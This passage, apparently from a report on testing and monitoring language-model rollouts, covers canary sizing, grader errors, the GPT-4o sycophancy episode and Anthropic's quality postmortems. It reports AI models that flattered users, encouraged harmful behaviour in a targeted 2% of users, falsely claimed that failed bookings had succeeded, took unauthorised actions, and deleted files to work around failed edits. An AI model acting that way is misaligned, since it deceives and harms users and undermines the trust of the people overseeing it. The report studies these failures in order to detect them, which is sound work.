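Another option is a group sequential test, which checks the data at a few points planned in advance. Spotify's *What is Sequential Testing?* gives the example of checking after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned sample, and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the four checks. This has more statistical power than a test that allows stopping at any moment, but the developer must estimate the maximum sample size beforehand. It suits graders that return results once a day, while crashes need continuous monitoring.

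Switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself prevent false alarms from peeking. Spotify found that the default Bayesian method on most commercial platforms, which stops the test when the new version is probably better or worse, produces as many false alarms as ordinary peeking.

Sequential tests can be very fast when the signal is clear. At Netflix, one took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. The company's earlier method would have taken at least half an hour. A language model developer is unlikely to detect bad answers that quickly, because a person or a grader has to read them first.

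### Choosing steps and soak periods

With a smaller canary, a bad update harms fewer people each day but takes longer to detect. The next table compares three sizes for the same hypothetical service.

| Canary | Conversations a day | Time to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 | Ruined replies per hour if the update spoils 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 2.4 days | 830 |
| 1% | 1 million | Under 6 hours | 8,300 |
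| 10% | 10 million | 34 minutes | 83,000 |

A smaller canary doesn't reduce the harm a rare fault does before it is detected. At any of these sizes, the developer needs 235,000 canary conversations to detect the fault, and about 47 of them will contain it. A small first step mainly protects people from common, severe faults. Those show up within a few dozen conversations, so the harm they do depends on how quickly somebody reacts.

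The first step should therefore be smaller when the graders are slower. If they take six hours to return results, a 1% canary will handle 250,000 conversations before anyone sees the first score. A sensible plan for this service might be to hold the rollout at 0.1% for several hours to catch crashes and garbled text, then at 1% for a week to look for rarer faults, and at 10% for another week. A 50% step would give the most statistical power, but a service this large would rarely need that much.

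Each step needs a soak period because more traffic cannot make up for a short run. A canary that collects its sample in six hours will miss people who use the service at other times of day, and one that ends on Friday will miss weekend use. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to complete one unit of work. If an agent's tasks take two days, none of them will finish during a one-day canary. The Claude Code memory bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a 30-minute canary of any size would have missed it.

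Cloud services can enforce a soak period automatically. Amazon Web Services' *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes sending a small portion of traffic to a new model and monitoring it for a "baking period". If an alarm goes off, the system can return traffic to the old model without waiting for a person.

A slow rollout delays the benefits of a good update. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) contrasts Apple's fixed seven-day schedule for phased app releases with an algorithm that chooses the next percentage from the results so far and a limit on acceptable risk. The algorithm could save time when an update clearly works. It should not shorten the soak period, though, because harm that takes a week to appear will not be in the early results.

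### When the graders are wrong

The sample sizes above assume that the developer correctly identifies every fault. With millions of conversations, a language model will usually review them first, and even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases of a rare fault.

Suppose the update produces a fault in 0.02% of conversations and the old version in 0.01%. The grader catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean conversations. In a million conversations from each group, it will flag about 1,000 clean ones, plus 180 real faults in the canary group and 90 in the control group. The fault rate has doubled, but the number of flags rises by only 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180. To detect the difference, the developer would need about 2.2 million conversations in each group, compared with 235,000 if the grader made no errors.

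Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be false. A developer can correct the overall rate with the formula

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of faults caught − false-alarm rate)

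For the canary in the example, this gives (0.00118 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0002, the correct fault rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the developer believes that rate is 0.11% when it is really 0.10%, the formula will give less than half the true fault rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for such estimates, which at least show the uncertainty.

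For rare faults, it is usually better to have people check the flagged conversations. The two groups in the example produce about 2,270 flags a day combined, which a team of reviewers could read. If the reviewers remove all the false alarms, the developer needs only about 262,000 conversations in each group. Reviewers should not know which version wrote a reply. When a measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues similarly rerun the grader and send the most influential cases to experts before they accept the change as real.

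A simultaneous control group cancels false alarms only if the grader makes them equally often for both versions. If the new model's writing style raises the grader's false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the canary will get 100 extra flags per million conversations, about as many as the real doubling would cause.

Graders also miss faults, and checking the conversations they flag doesn't reveal the ones they missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, found that a model grader caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. With such a grader, ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 1.5 million conversations without a flag, five times as many as with a grader that caught every fault. If the grader cannot recognise a kind of fault at all, no number of unflagged conversations can rule it out. The developer can test the grader by planting known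 faulty replies among the conversations and counting how many it flags.

### Repeat users, small groups, slow effects and overlapping tests

The formulas treat every conversation as independent, but many conversations come from the same people. Someone who writes about a delusion one day may well write about it again the next. If each user has m conversations and ρ is the correlation between conversations from the same user, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.25, the developer needs 470,000 conversations instead of 235,000.

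The rule of three can fail badly for the same reason. If 300,000 clean conversations come from 60,000 people, and the fault always affects certain people and never others, the developer has ruled out only rates above 1 in 20,000 people.

Zhao and colleagues found that repeat users raised the false-alarm rate of an ordinary sequential test, and that several corrections brought it below 5%. One correction divides the users at random into ten groups, recalculates the metric with each group left out, and uses the differences to estimate the uncertainty. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* calls the added difficulty of repeated measurements "the peeking problem 2.0".

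An average over all users can also conceal serious harm to a few of them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share held for conversations, the 1% canary in the example would include 100 such conversations a day. Suppose the update raised the share of harmful replies in them from 5% to 10%. A developer who examined these conversations separately would need about 430 in each group, or just over four days, to detect the change. The same change would raise a total harm rate of 10 per 100,000 conversations to only 10.5, which would take 64 days to detect.

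To examine a group separately, the developer has to choose its members based on what people wrote before they got the update. Otherwise, a more reassuring model might lead some people to say less about their symptoms, and they would not be counted. OpenAI acknowledges that a detector sensitive enough to find most of these conversations will also flag some that don't belong.

To detect slow effects, developers have to follow the same users over time. In a document on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across many messages, so a grader that reads one reply at a time may miss them. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, longer than most developers will delay a full release. A developer can still study it by releasing the update to nearly everyone and keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for several months, provided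 the old version has no serious fault.

Finally, several tests may run at once. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, while Zhao and colleagues describe a system that runs many in parallel, each with its own random assignment. Separate assignment spreads each test's users evenly across the groups in the other tests, so one update doesn't usually distort another's results. But it can leave harmful combinations almost untested. If a new system prompt and a new memory feature each go to 1% of users, only 0.01% of users will get both. In the hypothetical service, that is 10,000 conversations a day. A fault that affects 20 in 100,000 conversations with both updates would appear only twice a day during the tests, but 20,000 times a day once everyone has both. The developer should run a canary of the two updates together before releasing both to everyone.

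## Reading thumbs-up and engagement results

A large enough A/B test will measure precisely how much users like an update. But users may like an update because it made the model worse in a way they enjoy. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering.

### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

The update included a new reward signal based on users' ratings, as well as changes meant to make better use of ChatGPT's memory and newer data.

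*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company picked the final version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

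Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised people extravagantly. The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

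OpenAI launched HH anyway because its test results were good.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout began |
| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
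| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback was complete for free users, with paying users to follow |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its longer account |

The Tuesday entry comes from posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Fortune. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

The rollback restored a model that also flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. It was probably also the control in the A/B test, since most people were using it. If so, even a test that measured flattery would have shown only how much more HH flattered users than GG did. A developer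 therefore needs a fixed limit on flattery as well as a comparison with the current version.

Test users liked HH, but it drew complaints from the public. The Times attributes the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. One of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. A few thousand people sharing such answers can expose a fault even when most users enjoy it.

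### Which reforms OpenAI carried out

OpenAI made promises in both accounts. The table shows how far there is public evidence that it kept them.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Done for GPT-5 |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Done for GPT-5, at least for sycophancy |
| Train and instruct models not to flatter | GPT-5 flattered people less |
| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour | Partly done, through tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance |
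| Let behavioural problems block a launch | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, though over dishonesty and unauthorised actions, not tone |
| Let users choose among personalities | Done by November 2025 |
| Announce subtle updates and their limitations | Done for an update of October 2025; unclear for others |
| Run an opt-in alpha for some updates | Unclear for routine ChatGPT updates |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Outsiders cannot tell |
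| Seek broader, "democratic" feedback on default behaviour | Unclear |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight than momentary feedback | Doubtful |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the rollback, provides the strongest evidence. On a set of prompts designed to elicit flattery, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, a measurement it lacked in April, and found that it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

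In April, OpenAI was studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT but had not made it part of release testing. By October, it had tests for it. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the model's August version with the one it launched on 3 October, which it had improved with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

The last promise in the table is doubtful because OpenAI has continued to rely on quick feedback. GPT-5 came with a router that decides which model answers each question, and OpenAI trains it partly on how often people prefer its responses. It also trains the router on measured correctness, which should limit the harm from relying on preferences. In late 2025 Altman told staff to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025). Those signals include one-click ratings. OpenAI can use them without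 repeating the April mistake, provided it lets other measures override them.

### What a rating measures

A thumbs-up records how someone felt when they read an answer. For example, someone who asks whether to confront their sister about money will usually rate the advice before the confrontation happens.

Few people leave ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. A developer who relies on such reactions learns very little about users who leave after getting a wrong answer, for example to a tax question.

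Users also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version that took their side. They rated the answers 9% higher in quality than the other half did, and rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

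The comparison was stark, however. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the other chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to rate that chatbot poorly. The two other experiments avoid this problem by using imagined disputes in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on people's judgement were larger.

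Most of these results concern what people said they would do. The researchers came closest to measuring conduct when they analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

People also struggle to notice when flattery has misled them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more and a less sycophantic assistant, and mostly didn't notice that the two treated them differently. Some blamed their own prompts for the more sycophantic assistant's failings. One participant had a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly, and gave the less sycophantic assistant a low reliability score because it had disagreed.

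Ratings from real use show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude agreed that the person was the victim of a plot. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs with the model's help. The share was well below average when people had already acted or made judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values, and many of those people expressed regret.

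This suggests that ratings reflect such harm only once the person has recognised it. The study could not show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so it does not prove that the harmful content caused the thumbs-up. But if people had noticed the harmful content and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

### Training on approval and choosing releases by it

OpenAI used approval from users twice in April, once as a reward in training and again in choosing HH over the other candidates. A developer can make either mistake without the other.

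Training a model on thumbs-up makes many small adjustments towards whatever earns approval, so it can produce ways of pleasing people that nobody intended. Using thumbs-up to choose among a few finished candidates creates no new behaviour, but it favours the candidate that flatters most. A developer who does both loses an independent check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them.

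In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them. When only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In another setting, the model learned to say that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed.

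Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. When the researchers used another model to filter out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of travelling.

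All the users in the experiment were simulated. The profiles of vulnerable users often stated explicitly that they were gullible, although the researchers report that this detail was not essential. The experiment shows what such training can do, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for training a chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. They tested two strengths of this reward against a version trained without it, in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per group.

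| Version | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate reward | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Strong reward | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The strong version would have won any A/B test judged on hearts. People often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so it learned to sometimes end conversations for no reason. The moderate version's gain (p = 0.034) is less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned users to versions but treated every prompt as independent. The strong version's effect is large enough to hold up despite this problem.

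Han and colleagues also propose using predicted hearts to decide on releases. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in live reactions. But the predictor gave low scores to some proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so relying on it could block an update that made the model more honest. The researchers say it should only be used with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

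A company could remove all ratings from training and still release the most flattering of five candidate models because users liked it. Using a broader reward in training helps but does not fully solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers as human judges might, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Selecting answers this way neither increased nor reduced the share that encouraged people to give up their own judgement.

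### Return visits can mean value or dependence

A rise in use is not evidence of benefit, because someone who comes back every day may have found a good tutor or may be unable to make a decision alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

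High engagement can be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses chat logs from people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. After either the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. An update that made such messages more common could easily improve a developer's time-spent figures.

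Measures of engagement can also conflict. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version raised the share of people who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points, but sessions became 19% shorter and total active time did not change. A team's decision to ship this version would have depended on whether it wanted more return visits or longer sessions. These numbers don't measure whether people were getting what they needed faster.

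Users' strong attachment to a model makes it difficult to judge, even after years of use. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them objected fiercely and said that newer models did not understand them in the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found some people who valued ChatGPT's validation as emotional support and others who said that constant praise had made its feedback meaningless. It would be wrong to dismiss the first group as addicts, but we cannot tell from their daily visits whether the model is good for them.

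Developers have commercial reasons to read these results favourably. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### How an average hides harm to a few

Suppose an update raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82% among 98% of users, and lowers it from 80% to 50% among the other 2%. The overall share still rises, to 81.4%, so the update looks like an improvement.

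A developer could find that problem by breaking down the ratings by group. Flattery is harder to find because the people it harms may like it, and their ratings would then rise along with everyone else's. In that case, the developer has to examine what the model wrote to each group.

Flattery is also more common in some subjects than in others. Willison quotes Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, far more than in other areas.

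### What approval is still good for

Ratings are still useful. OpenAI considers them informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Like voters in a codename test, users notice obvious faults such as a needless refusal, and they report them without being paid. User feedback was also one of the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw HH.

Ratings are also somewhat related to lasting satisfaction. New users of Meta's chatbot whose first-day share of thumbs-down was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Those whose share of hearts was 10 points higher had 8% higher odds. But these are correlations, and a more flattering chatbot could increase both approval and return visits.

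A fall in approval is therefore more informative than a rise. When approval falls, a developer should have someone read the conversations behind the ratings, but it should not widen the rollout just because approval rises. Approval may also fall for a harmless reason. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI might have had to keep the flattery if it had blocked every update that lowered ratings.

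### Better measures

Delayed ratings give people time to find out whether an answer was any good. A developer could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they had followed the advice and would want similar advice again. To detect a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 75%, the developer would need about 1,100 replies from each group. If one person in 20 replied, it would have to invite 22,000 people per group, which a large service could do in an afternoon. However, those who reply may be unusually happy or angry, and someone who still believes a delusion will still approve of the chatbot that encouraged it.

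The developer therefore also needs to measure outcomes that do not depend on people's opinion of the model. It could ask volunteers in each group to complete a standard questionnaire on loneliness, mood and time spent with other people, at the start and again after a month or more. The results will come too late for a two-week rollout but can inform the next update. Too few people may answer to reveal rare harm.

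Decisions are quicker to measure. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants made some decisions alone, some after talking to a chatbot about as agreeable as ChatGPT, and some after talking to a more flattering one. The only difference between the chatbots was that the flattering one was instructed to help people feel confident in the choice they were already leaning towards. A developer could test its old and new models the same way before release. This would avoid the main weakness of the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, because neither model would be instructed to condemn the user.

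Testing directly for sycophancy takes even fewer resources. The developer can describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side, and count how often its replies support both people. The developer can also use disputes that people have already judged. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts in which online readers agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models' replies supported the writer in 51% of cases on average. Because a model can be sycophantic toward only a small group of users, the developer should also run a grader on real replies from the A/B test and separate the results by subject, such as relationships, health and spirituality.

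Users can help detect flattery if the developer asks a more specific question than whether they liked the answer. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on qualities such as uncritical agreement, and gave the deliberately flattering ones much higher scores (a difference of 2.3 standard deviations). Ordinary flattery is subtler, so such a survey should supplement the graders, not replace them.

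Finally, expert testers should be able to stop a release. Their impressions are subjective, so letting them block any update over a vague feeling might stop many good ones. A reasonable rule is that a written objection holds the rollout until somebody has tested the specific concern. In April 2025, testing for flattery might have taken only a day or two, because OpenAI already had HH's replies from the A/B test and could have had people or a grader compare them with the old version's.

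## Watching for faults while the rollout is under way

A developer that doesn't trust approval ratings can watch several other signals as an update spreads. Some reveal a broken service within minutes. If the service works but its answers get worse, the cause is much harder to find. Anthropic twice took weeks to find it, even though its users had complained early on.

### Signals besides approval

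The delays in this table are rough and depend on the size of the service.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Minutes | Bad answers that arrive normally |
| Tool failures | Minutes | Failures that the agent works around |
| Safety classifiers | Minutes | Ordinary mistakes; traffic they don't run on |
| Refusal rates | Hours | Whether the refusals were right |
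| Graders on sampled conversations | Hours | Rare faults; faults outside their instructions |
| Support reports | Hours to days | Faults that users don't notice |
| Public complaints | Days to weeks | The cause; users who stay quiet |

Error rates reveal faults quickly because software can detect a failed request without interpreting its content. On 22 September 2026, requests to several Claude models began failing at 00:50 UTC, and Anthropic posted a public notice seven minutes later, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Error rates also show whether a repair has worked. During a failure on 16 June, Anthropic announced a fix at 18:00, but about 10% of requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing until 19:20, according to *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

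Tool failures are almost as quick to count, but an agent that works around a failed tool may leave little trace of the problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's Codex could not apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the whole file and then rewrote it. The result was usually correct, but an interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file. Developers should therefore count retries and deletions as well as final failures.

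A control group shows whether the update changed the refusal rate, but not whether the change was good. A model that refuses less may have stopped turning away harmless requests or started accepting dangerous ones. Someone has to read a sample of both kinds of request to find out.

A lack of alerts from a safety classifier is reassuring only if the classifier is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological risks did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on its models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own account, traces the gap to a switch meant for internal testing, which stopped the classifier from blocking messages and from recording what it would have flagged. The system handled about 133 million conversations with some 50,000 people. Anthropic later scanned the saved conversations, manually checked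 62 that were flagged, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. A developer can catch a gap like this by regularly sending a known dangerous test message through every route and checking that it triggers an alert.

Users report faults that nobody thought to measure, but they can rarely see the cause. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes letting GPT-6 Astra run a team of agents for 35 hours on a variant of Python. The agents used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing of value, and he then had the same trouble with Astra in ordinary programming. An engineer at OpenAI could not tell from his account whether the fault was in the model, the harness, the servers or Ronacher's own setup.

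### How privacy limits inspection

Engineers could often answer that question by reading the conversations that went wrong, but privacy rules may stop them. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can see conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this kept them from examining conversations they needed to reproduce faults. The conversations they could read most easily came from people who had noticed something wrong, so subtle errors were probably underrepresented.

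Summaries avoid exposing individual conversations but can miss rare faults. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, gives employees broad patterns and no raw text, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. It also leaves out results that could identify small groups, so a fault that affects only a few dozen people could be left out too.

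A developer can partly solve the problem by recording how the service produced each answer, without keeping the text. The record would include the model version, server, settings, prompt version and any experiments that were running. In October 2025 OpenAI added some of these details to feedback from Codex users, which let its engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer.

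### August and September 2025

Anthropic's *最近発生した 3 件の問題のポストモーテム* (2025), a Japanese translation of "A postmortem of three recent issues", explains how three faults in the company's serving software went unnoticed.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
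| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% for requests made to Claude through Amazon's cloud service and was less than 0.0004% for those made through Google's.

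About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault that affects few requests can still reach many users, because each user sends many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. The actual requests were not independent, because the server that handled one message usually handled the follow-ups too. As a result, some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

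On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may well be accurate as an average, but it gave customers little idea how many of them had received bad answers.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it normally sends changes to a small canary group first. The evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on evaluations with noisy results.

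The company did not explain exactly why its canaries missed the faults, but one possible reason is that the routing error at first affected very few requests. If the wrong server cut the success rate on some task from 70% to 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate by only 0.08 percentage points. A developer would need about 5.2 million scored tasks in each group to detect that reliably. When 16% of requests were misrouted, about 13,000 would have been enough, but by then the fault was no longer confined to a small group. The fault became serious after an adjustment to server loads, which engineers may have judged by speed and errors rather than answer quality.

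The compiler bug was hard to find because it was intermittent. On Google's chips, Claude's software used a fast approximate method to find the most likely next tokens. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely token. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper error in the approximate method. Whether the error appeared depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the error in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change from that model anyway. It then switched to an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

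InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and Anthropic's plan to rely on more evaluations. He had a point, since a test comparing the approximate method with an exact one could have caught the error directly, but only if it used one of the affected configurations.

Complaints surged on 29 August, the day of the change to server loads, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It had no clear way to match reports to recent changes. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and has promised to run quality checks continuously on the live system. It also added a test for stray foreign characters to its release process.

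### March and April 2026

In the next episode, the faults were in Claude Code and the API was working properly, so checks on the serving system would not have prevented it. Three changes caused the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on.

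| Change | Live in 2026 | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse answers, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It appeared only after a session had been idle, and unrelated experiments obscured it |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | The first set of evaluations showed no decline |

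Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the program. It had correctly predicted the effects on intelligence and speed from its tests, but it could not use them to predict how much customers would mind. It might have learned that from a trial with a small share of users before it changed the default for everyone.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and staff use. Testing the public version did not help much either, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with message queues made it even harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the related code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the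 bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Users had also noticed that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text that the servers have recently processed. The bug kept changing that text by removing old reasoning on every turn, so the servers had to process it again. Anthropic believes this explains the complaints. It might have found the bug sooner by charting reprocessed text in resumed sessions than by using any measure of answer quality.

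The word limits were introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could easily have blamed the new model for worse code. Anthropic found the real cause by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each. This revealed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which a fault in the new weights could not have explained.

### How three partial changes looked like random variation

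Each change affected different people at different times. For example, one daily Claude Code customer might keep the default settings and finish each session without a break, while another might always choose high effort and return to sessions left open overnight.

| Date in 2026 | Default settings, no breaks | High effort, resumed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Worse | Normal |
| 30 March | Worse | Worse |
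| 8 April | Normal | Worse |
| 12 April | Normal | Normal |
| 17 April | Worse | Worse |
| 21 April | Normal | Normal |

On 8 April the first customer would have said that Anthropic had fixed the problem, and the second that it was as bad as ever. A developer using the API would not have noticed a problem at all. Only two of the changes overlapped, but the word limits began six days after the reasoning bug ended, so the old problem would have seemed to be returning.

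Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first had trouble distinguishing the user reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the faults. The total number of complaints would not have helped much, because its rise and fall did not match any single release. To see the pattern, someone would first have to separate the complaints by program version, effort setting and whether the user had resumed an old session.

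Complaints that contradict one another are only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems".

### The remedies Anthropic adopted

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version it uses to test new features. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model should now reach only that model. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

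The prompt tests are the most convincing of these, because such a test found the harmful line. Using the public build might not have exposed the reasoning bug, because the display change suppressed it there too. A gradual rollout would have helped with that bug only if somebody had compared resumed sessions separately.

### OpenAI's two investigations of Codex

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Neither staff use nor the main product figures showed anything wrong. The Codex team moved all of OpenAI's staff onto the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

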